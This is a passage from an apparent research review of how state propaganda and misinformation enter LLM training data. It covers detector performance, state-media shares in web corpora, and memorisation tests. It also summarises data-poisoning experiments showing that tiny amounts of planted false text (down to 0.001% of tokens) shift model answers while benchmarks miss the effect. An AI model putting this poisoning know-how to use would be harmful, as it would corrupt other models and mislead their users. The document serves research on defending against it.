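The study shows that Pravda citations are rare for ordinary questions, but it cannot rule out an effect of training. A model that learned a false claim in training can repeat it without citing anything. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 answers that supported false claims must have come from something else, such as another website, the model's training or a guess. The sample is also small, with 13 different prompts.

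Data voids and grooming can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. A propagandist who invents a scandal and publishes the only pages about it both creates a data void and fills it.

Several newer measurements point to search as an important route:

- NewsGuard found that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims doubled in the year to August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had given chatbots web access in that time and made them decline fewer questions. The comparison cannot separate the two changes.
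- The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation that the EU has sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers served the propaganda and 52% rejected or debunked it. All five models cited the organisation favourably at least once. Some of the models were old, and OpenAI said it had already retired the one tested.
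- In an audit of 11 chatbots, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that they repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the different sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language.
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did well, though NPR advises more caution with the AI summaries in some search engines. Many of these falsehoods were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training.

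Chat assistants can also draw on unreliable sources when they search the web. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

A direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions with web search on and off. If most of the false answers disappear without search, a blocklist in the search tool would help more than one applied to the pretraining corpus. A chatbot based on TildeOpen would need both blocklists if it could search the web.

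### How well detectors find propaganda page by page

A detector that classifies each page by its text could, in principle, remove propaganda and keep the articles that refute it. Researchers usually measure such detectors by precision (the share of flagged pages that are propaganda) and recall (the share of propaganda pages that are flagged). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

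*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a competition using 9,557 Telegram posts in Ukrainian and Russian. Media experts had labelled the posts for ten manipulation techniques, such as loaded language, appeals to fear and cherry-picking. Teams had to name the techniques in each post and, in a separate task, mark the manipulative passages.

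The same team won both tasks, with an F1 of 0.494 for naming techniques and 0.641 for marking passages. The first score is averaged over the ten techniques, so a mistake on a rare one like the straw man (345 posts) lowers it more than a mistake on a common one like loaded language (4,932 posts). A method without machine learning scored 0.389 on the second task.

The winners' paper, *Transforming Causal LLM into MLM Encoder for Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the labels are part of the problem. Three experts relabelled a small sample and disagreed because some of the definitions overlap. Without training on the labelled posts, GPT-4o scored only 0.32 for naming techniques, or 0.36 when told to reason step by step.

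Training on generated examples did not help either. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2025), the fourth-placed team, report in *Framing the Language* that the score of their Gemma 3 12B model fell from 0.42 to 0.36 when they trained it on generated posts. They suspect the posts lacked the slang and context of the war. Lapa's truth classifier also learned partly from generated text, so it could have a similar weakness.

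These scores do not carry over directly to web filtering, because about 68% of the posts were manipulative, a far higher share than on the web as a whole.

The SWARM dataset is closer to the web text that developers filter. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected search results about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Annotators read 2,183 pages and decided whether each one supported the narrative or merely discussed it, and 388 (18%) supported it. The table compares several detectors. The figures for wrongly flagged pages are calculated from the published precision and recall, and the last row shows what would happen if a topic filter removed every page in the dataset.

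| Method | Supporting pages caught | Other pages wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of propaganda domains | 35% | 10% | 0.39 |
| XLM-R, trained on the labels | 64% | 19% | 0.51 |
| SetFit, trained on the labels | 44% | 6% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77% | 13% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the original language | 70% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Removing every page on these topics | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

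Of the 251 supporting pages the blocklist missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government or similar sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz that called sanctions on Russia a "boomerang" for Europe. The list caught 69% of the supporting pages in Russian but only 4% in German. This only partly matches Tilde's experience, since Tilde's lists left a noticeable amount of propaganda in its Russian text.

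XLM-R and SetFit are small enough that they could score billions of pages, but their training data included only 388 pages that supported a narrative. More labelled pages might improve them considerably. The larger language models did better but cost far more to run, and all except GPT-5.4 often mistook a neutral page about a narrative for one that supported it.

People find the distinction hard as well. Annotators disagreed on a quarter of the pages that discuss whether the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 5% of those that discuss whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. Some of the narratives, such as that European foreign policy has double standards, are also opinions that many people hold without any Russian influence. A developer who removed every page that supports these narratives would filter out political opinions as well as falsehoods.

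### Why rare propaganda is expensive to remove

Propaganda is a much smaller share of a general web corpus than of SWARM, so even a good detector will mostly flag harmless pages. Suppose a hypothetical corpus has 10 million pages, of which 0.2%, or 20,000, are propaganda. A detector catches 90% of the propaganda and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9.98 million pages. It removes 18,000 propaganda pages and 499,000 harmless pages, so only 3.5% of the pages it removes are propaganda.

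The table adds three other thresholds, on the assumption that the detector's scores for propaganda and for good pages are each normally distributed, with the same spread.

| Threshold | Propaganda caught | Good pages wrongly flagged | Propaganda pages kept | Good pages removed | Propaganda among removed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 95% | 10% | 1,000 | 998,000 | 1.9% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 2,000 | 499,000 | 3.5% |
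| Looser | 73% | 1% | 5,400 | 99,800 | 12.8% |
| Much looser | 43% | 0.1% | 11,400 | 9,980 | 46.3% |

Compared with the original threshold, the stricter one removes 1,000 more propaganda pages and 499,000 more good pages. The looser one keeps 399,200 more good pages but also keeps 3,400 more propaganda pages.

The original detector already does better than GPT-5.4 did on SWARM, with 90% recall instead of 70% and a similar false positive rate. But SWARM contains only pages from searches about propaganda narratives. On the open web, pages such as recipes and articles about comets should be easy to classify correctly, so a detector's false positive rate could be well below 5%.

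Losing 5% of the good pages may also be acceptable, because DCLM's quality filter discards 90% of the pages it scores, and the filter here cuts the share of propaganda from 0.2% to 0.02%. The greater concern is that the lost pages may be concentrated in a few subjects. If all the propaganda and all the false positives are among a million pages about politics and war, the filter removes about half of the good pages on those subjects.

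Even so, the filter could make a model's answers more accurate. It keeps 10% of the propaganda and 49% of the good pages, so *r* in the voting model is 0.10 / 0.49, or about 0.2. Propaganda then falls from 2% of the pages on these subjects to 0.4%. The benefit would be smaller if many of the good pages the filter removes refuted the propaganda.

A developer could save many of the good pages by having a large language model check only the 517,000 pages that the small detector flags. If the large model caught 70% of the propaganda and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, roughly as GPT-5.4 did on SWARM, the two checks together would remove 12,600 propaganda pages and about 25,000 good ones. The actual number of good pages removed would probably be higher, because both models can wrongly flag neutral articles about propaganda.

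### How often developers report filtering for falsehoods

Few developers report any filter against false content. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. These strategies include toxicity classifiers, lists of offensive words, similarity to trusted text and blocklists of websites. None of the eight is specifically aimed at falsehoods. The survey lists only Falcon as using website blocklists, and it found no mention of a filtering strategy in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

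The survey may have missed some filters, because its search terms included "toxic", "bias" and "hate" but not "misinformation" or "propaganda". Some developers, such as Google for Gemini, say only that they filter according to their safety policies, which could cover false content. The models in the survey date from 2024 or earlier, before Lapa and TildeOpen. Bergmanis and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had previously used an approach like theirs to filter state propaganda from training data.

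## State media that passes quality filters

Much state media is well written and accurate, so a filter that scores text for grammar or truth would probably keep it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the websites of known state outlets, which supply about 0.2% of recent English pages but nearly 18% of Uyghur ones. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) searched another corpus for text written to Chinese government orders. It also found that training a model on such text made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government.

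### Finding state media by web address

Li and colleagues started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media companies around the world. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest web addresses for each newspaper, channel and news agency in the database, then checked the addresses by hand, which left 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. They extracted every page with a matching address from the two corpora, then dropped the smallest languages and any country with fewer than 10,000 such pages.

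The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About 79 million are in English. Many articles appear more than once because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot. Counting each URL once leaves 58 million.

All these pages had passed FineWeb's language identification and filtering rules. But FineWeb has no quality scorer, so the audit does not show how one would rate state media. Evidence on news in general is mixed, since GPT-3's classifier favoured news and DCLM's may have learned to give it lower scores.

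State Media Monitor gives each company one of seven levels of control, based on its funding, its ownership and management, and who makes its editorial decisions. Li and colleagues merged the seven levels into two labels, neither of which depends on whether the articles are true. "Controlled" covers companies that the state runs, and public or private ones that it has captured. "Independent" covers companies such as the BBC, which have some tie to the state but make their own editorial decisions.

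### Why the controlled share rose to 93%

State media fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, while the controlled share of it rose from 39% to 93%. Multiplying these figures shows what happened to each group:

| | Mid-2013 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, share of state media | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
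| Independent outlets, share of all English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Pages from controlled outlets became only slightly more common. Pages from independent outlets almost disappeared.

Most of the change happened in two jumps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The controlled share then rose from about 70% in late 2023 to about 80% during 2024 and 93% by mid-2025, as independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled pages changed much less.

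Li and colleagues conclude that independent publishers had begun to block crawlers. A website can do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The researchers infer the blocking from page counts and do not report checking the outlets' files, so changes in how Common Crawl picks pages may also have affected the counts. Waight and colleagues give another reason why state text is easy to collect. State-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that has weakened other news media, and they often make their articles free to read.

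The figures also depend on when State Media Monitor assigned its labels, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, counted as independent until 2025, when State Media Monitor reclassified it as controlled. This moved about 9.2 million English pages into the controlled group, more than the 8.3 million from all the Russian outlets. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so relabelling accounts for 11 points of the 93% found with the 2025 labels.

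### Languages that depend on state media

State media makes up much more of the text in some small languages. The last column of this table is the share from state media multiplied by the share of those pages with the controlled label.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | From controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
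| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |

About two fifths of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from outlets with no label, so the true figures for controlled outlets could be higher.

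A developer who removed all state media would lose more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages. The Uyghur corpus is already tiny, and web text in languages with so little of it is often poor, so edited news may be among the best text available. In Māori and Nynorsk, the same filter would remove the work of independent public broadcasters but no state-controlled media.

State media in a language may also be foreign. Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, contributes only 323 pages in languages other than English, so most of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages from state media must come from other countries' broadcasters. Li and colleagues do not break down the Uyghur pages by outlet. Chinese state outlets and the US government-funded Radio Free Asia are both labeled "controlled", although they take opposing views of the Chinese government.

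### Chinese state text on other people's websites

Searching by web address misses state text that other websites have copied, so Waight and colleagues searched for the wording itself. They used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 423,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

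The researchers compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned corpus derived from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they listed every run of five consecutive words and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 0 if the documents share no such run and 1 if the runs match completely. They counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants then checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs contained text copied from one document to the other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

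About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated text. With the same method, only 0.13% matched articles from Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of similar size, so state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. The paper also gives a figure of 41 times, but that counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site and misses copies elsewhere.

The match rate varied widely by subject. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall average rate.

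Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A blocklist of state outlets would therefore miss most of this text, even if every address on it were correct. Copying may help explain why Li and colleagues found that state media supplies just 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2, although the two studies also used different corpora and definitions.

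Most of the matching documents are not full reprints. Many are web pages that combine several items, and others are original texts that use stock phrases of Chinese officials. A match is good evidence that a page contains state wording, but the page as a whole may not promote the government's view.

### What commercial models have memorised

Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, but a model can sometimes complete a passage that appeared many times in that data. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that are typical of the rest. They gave three GPT models and two Claude models the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

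The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high as the share of ordinary phrases they had memorised. Waight and colleagues counted the endings that followed each opening in a sample of CulturaX, and found that the state phrases were typically harder to predict than the ordinary ones. This suggests that the models didn't complete the state phrases simply because official language is formulaic.

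The test is strong evidence that the models were trained on these phrases, but weaker evidence of where the phrases came from, since they also appear on ordinary websites. The researchers also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which suggests that the training data included whole articles as well as stock phrases.

Solomon Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. Larger models usually memorise more, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test, which the project's page *Memorization Evidence* describes. The newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were told to continue the text without commenting on it. They could also write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older models. The scoring program now looks for the best match anywhere in the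 answer, and a longer answer gives it more places to find one.

### Training a model on scripted news

Only one of the six studies in the *Nature* paper changed a model's training data and measured the effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had read very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that followed government scripts
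- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- CulturaX documents of similar length, with little or no wording in common with state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained all the copies to follow instructions, using the same English examples, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the copy's answer or the original model's answer was more favourable to China.

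After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most 3.3 million tokens), the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had made no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. This comparison is more informative than the 80% figure because it separates the effect of the scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese or more news on similar subjects.

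The researchers asked the models whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on CulturaX both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. English answers changed less. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, so later training can offset part of it.

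The experiment is causal evidence that state-scripted text can change a model's answers, but it does not show how much such text has changed any commercial model. The test models were trained on the scripted news last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. Scripted news also made up all of the added text, whereas state-coordinated documents are 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. A more direct test would train two models on a Chinese corpus, one with the matching documents and one without, but nobody has reported doing this.

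### The same question in two languages

The evidence from commercial models is correlational. A model answering in Chinese relies more on the Chinese text in its training data, so if state media influences its answers, those about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on China. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, on questions that were not about China.

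When language models were the judges, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Other causes besides state media are possible. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably without any direction from the government. Censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web, and filtering out every state article would not restore it.

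Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, questions in the national language were more likely than questions in English to produce answers that favoured the government. The researchers mostly did not find this pattern when they asked about China or the United States in the same languages, which makes it less likely that those languages produce warmer answers about politics in general. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of state media from the effects of all those differences. The researchers say that no single study settles the matter, but they argue that the influence of state media explains all six results better than the alternatives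 do.

Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how favourable current models are to its government in its language. If the relationship is linear, press freedom accounts for 79% of the variation between countries. The newer audit adds China to the original 37 countries. It excludes questions that a model refused to answer, according to the project's *Cross-National Audit* page. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. The results could therefore be misleading for models that refuse the most sensitive questions.

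Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable their answers about China were. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were the most favourable in both English and Chinese. Its developer is a Chinese company, so Chinese regulation and the company's choices in later training could be causes, as well as the pretraining data.

### Why slant is hard to score

A truth scorer has more to work with than a grammar scorer, but much of what makes state media one-sided is not false.

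Li and colleagues compared how Russian and Ukrainian state outlets cover Crimea, using language models to extract individual facts from 269,001 articles. Russian outlets report that 96.77% of Crimean voters chose to join Russia in the 2014 referendum. That is the official result, so a scorer that checked the figure would mark it as correct. Ukrainian outlets report that the vote took place under pressure from the Russian military, which the Russian articles tend to leave out. Russian outlets also write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it.

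Both sides also cover the November 2018 naval incident in the Kerch Strait and largely agree on the numbers. Russian outlets report that three Ukrainian vessels crossed the border illegally and that Russia detained more than 20 sailors. Ukrainian outlets report that Russian ships fired on the vessels, seized them and captured 24 sailors. Scoring these reports would require knowing whose waters the vessels were in, which the two sides dispute.

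A developer could train a scorer to recognise a state's positions on disputed issues. In a test on English articles about Crimea, one of the most useful questions for telling Russian reporting from Ukrainian was whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. But someone has to list the disputes and decide which position to remove in each.

An outlet can also mislead through its choice of stories. The Russian outlets published about 216,000 English articles in this sample and the Ukrainian outlets about 4,000. When the researchers sorted the English facts into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 contained facts only from Russian articles. A filter that scores one page at a time cannot detect this kind of imbalance, even if it scores every page correctly.

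Li and colleagues also had four models look up state media articles to answer questions about 251 disputed territories. In half of the 16 settings, the models agreed with Wikipedia less than they had without the articles, and they agreed more in only two. Wikipedia's articles had the opposite effect, but this comparison is weak because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

### What a developer could remove or add

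The simplest filter would block every outlet labeled as controlled, but it would discard a lot of harmless text. The sample articles from WorldStateMedia include one from Azerbaijan's state news agency about how bees make honey and one from South Africa about a pop star's new album. State Media Monitor rates every outlet it lists from either country as controlled.

Matching the wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch copies on other websites. It would remove only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or less if the developer cut only the matching passages. But it would remove up to 24% of documents mentioning some political keywords, and the model might learn less about how China's government works. The method also requires a collection of known state text. Waight and colleagues have not released the full articles because they do not own the copyright, and developers would need similar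 collections for other countries.

Adding independent news may do more for balance in English than removing controlled news. If independent outlets returned to their 2013 level of 0.22% of pages, the controlled share of state media would fall from 93% to about 45%. A developer would have to delete about 95% of the controlled pages to reach the same share by deletion alone. Adding independent news depends on the publishers, who have good reasons to block crawlers and may want payment.

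### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Waight and colleagues avoid calling the Chinese articles "propaganda" because people also use the word to attack media they oppose, though other academics do use it for such text. "State-coordinated" describes how an article came about, which researchers can check, and leaves open whether the article is misleading.

Labels for outlets are easier to apply but can change suddenly. When State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media as controlled media, the new label also covered Voice of America reports from 2013. The label may fairly describe the agency in 2025, but it is a poor guide to articles written 12 years earlier, and a filter that used the 2025 labels would remove them all. Developers could avoid this by applying each year's label to that year's articles, which Li and colleagues plan to do in future work.

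Intent is no easier to use as a test. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the researchers behind the *Nature* paper, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past, but predicts that they will try in the future. China's scripts were meant for newspaper readers, so a filter aimed only at deliberate attempts to manipulate AI, such as the campaign that some researchers suspect is behind the Pravda network, would leave the scripts in the corpus.

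Official definitions also conflict. Tilde followed the EU's bans on Russian state outlets, while Russian law forbids what it calls LGBT propaganda. A developer following the Russian law would remove text that is legal throughout the EU and could keep every article from the outlets the EU has banned.

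## Training on measured amounts of false text

Every filter lets some false text through. Audits of real corpora can't show how much false text is enough to do harm, because nobody knows exactly how much the corpora contain. Some researchers have therefore added known amounts of false text to training data, much as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news. The amounts range from 0.001% of all training tokens to about two thirds of the statements on one subject. Even the smallest amount had a measurable effect, which standard benchmarks did not detect. Other researchers argue that developers should keep some unwanted text and label it, but their experiments did not include pretraining on labelled disinformation.

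### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of the tokens

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained models on versions of The Pile in which medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5 replaced a small part of the text. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, according to TechSpot. These models produced more harmful content on the targeted topics and also on medical topics that the false text did not cover.

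The researchers then lowered the amount of false text to look for a level that did no harm. The smallest amount was one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, all of it about vaccines. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, they report that this increased harmful content by 4.8%. It is unclear whether that is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful before, the new figure would be about 5.2% in the first case and 9.8% in the second.

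Judging whether a medical answer is harmful takes expertise. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the assessment by Alber and colleagues as a blinded clinical review, in which the reviewers do not know which model wrote each passage. Automatic tests were much less useful, because the corrupted models did about as well as the uncorrupted ones on five medical benchmarks. This would be expected if few of the benchmark questions concern the false claims. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) likewise reports that GPT-4o scored about the same on three medical benchmarks after training on corrupted medical examples.

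TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompts nor training the models to follow instructions repaired the damage. Alber and colleagues therefore built a check that picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationships between them in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the check's F1 score as 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm.

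The same method would be hard to apply to political disinformation. Medicine has large databases of relationships that experts agree on, but no such database could settle disputes like the one over the Kerch Strait incident.

### Why the share of the whole corpus can mislead

A figure like 0.001% sounds negligible because the comparison is with the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. Recipes and football reports do not tell a model whether a vaccine is safe. A better measure is the share of false text among all the text on the same subject:

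false share of the subject = false share of the corpus / subject's share of the corpus.

If 0.1% of a corpus is about vaccines, false vaccine text that makes up 0.001% of the corpus is 1% of the vaccine text. If only 0.01% of the corpus is about vaccines, the same amount of false text is 10%. Alber and colleagues chose 60 topics, which appear in an average of 0.075% of documents each (4.5% / 60), so the false share for a topic that common would be about 1.3%. The true figure could be higher, since many documents mention a topic only in passing.

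The next table shows an invented corpus of a billion pages, with 300 false pages on each of three subjects. A filter removes 80% of the false pages and 10% of the accurate ones.

| Subject | Accurate pages | False pages | False share of corpus | False share of subject | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | 300,000 | 300 | 0.00003% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| A regional election | 2,700 | 300 | 0.00003% | 10% | 2.4% |
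| An invented scandal at a small hospital | 20 | 300 | 0.00003% | 94% | 77% |

The filter works equally well on all three subjects, but most of the remaining pages about the hospital are false. It would have to catch more than 94% of the false pages for accurate pages to outnumber them. A developer who reports only that the filter reduced falsehoods to a tiny share of the corpus could miss a data void like this one.

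Some evidence from real corpora suggests that the share of false text on a subject matters more than the raw amount. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) compared open models' answers about 12 disputed medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, with the documents in the models' training corpora. The proportion of documents that supported a claim predicted the answers better than the number of such documents did. But 12 claims are a small sample, and a correlation can't rule out other causes.

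In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. They found that false preferences the models learned from 0.1% of the pretraining text survived later chat training. That text covered only about 100 comparisons between products or facts, so it may have far outweighed the accurate text on each one.

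### False capitals and a card game

In most of these studies, researchers ask a model about the false claim and count the wrong answers. Tian and Rizoiu also tested what happens when a decision depends on the claim. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on short statements about capital cities. They made a truthful and a false version of each model using the same training text, except that some added statements named the true capital in one version and a wrong one in the other, such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

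This matched design separates the effect of the falsehood from that of training on a narrow set of statements, which can damage a model even if they are all true. A 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points on MMLU after the false training. That was only 0.3 points more than it lost after the truthful training, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the medical study, a general benchmark would not have revealed the false facts.

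For the two smallest models, the corpus had 465 true statements about each of 43 capitals. Tian and Rizoiu added false statements for 11 of the countries. With 500 false statements per country, false text was about 21% of all tokens but 52% of the statements about each targeted capital, and the models preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 per country, the shares were 35% and 68%, and the models always preferred the false capital. These percentages leave out everything the models had read about France before the experiment. As with the scripted news, the new statements came last, which may have exaggerated their effect.

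The decision task is a game with eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program sends the model seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The four cities change each time, so each card has its own pattern of answers that would be correct if that city were the capital. Any two patterns differ in four of the seven answers. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single mistake does not change the pick. The program stays the same, so if two versions of a model lead to different picks on the same cards, the difference must come from their answers.

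The table gives the results for five of the eight models after 1,000 false statements per country, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False card picked, truthful training | False card picked, false training | Correct card picked, truthful training | Correct card picked, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
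| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

When asked directly, the models nearly always preferred the false capital, but they rarely picked the false card in the game. One possible reason is that the direct test used sentence openings much like those in the training text. The game tested knowledge of the capital in another form, so the models may have relied more on their original pretraining.

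Training on false text also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest pattern may belong to a third city. A search of the results for only the false claim would miss these errors.

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. After training on 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5 0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick changed from the correct card to the false one. Two truthful versions of the model, trained with different random seeds, differed in this way in only three games on average. In those 15 cases, the false statements had made the model's preference for the true capital very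 slight.

### What truthful correction repaired

A developer might try to repair a model already affected by false text by training it further. Tian and Rizoiu first continued training on text that did not mention the targeted countries. Afterward, the number of answers that began with a false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements restored the facts. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct tests. But in the game they picked the correct card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same training. The corrected models picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, and their answers to the seven questions had become almost random.

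This result comes from only three runs of one small model, and it depended on the false statements replacing the true ones. When the corpus contained both, the corrected models picked the right card 82.7% of the time and did not consistently do worse than models without the false training. Such a mixture is closer to the web, where accurate pages usually remain available. The correction also worsened game performance in Llama and Gemma models that had seen only true statements, so the extra training itself may have caused the decline.

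The experiment is still a reason to test corrected models on more than the corrected fact. For example, a developer who trains a model on rebuttals of propaganda, as the Lapa team did, could ask it whether the propaganda is true and also have it summarise events or advise on a decision.

### The arson story without its number

A question about a capital city has one correct answer, but real misinformation often combines several claims, so Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. These posts contained the false claim that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds over the fires, but only 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

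The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 tokens in the training run. Each version answered 12 prompts about the fires, such as a request for a short news brief, in each of three runs. The models trained on the false posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for the models trained on corrected posts and one for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson.

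Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the story.

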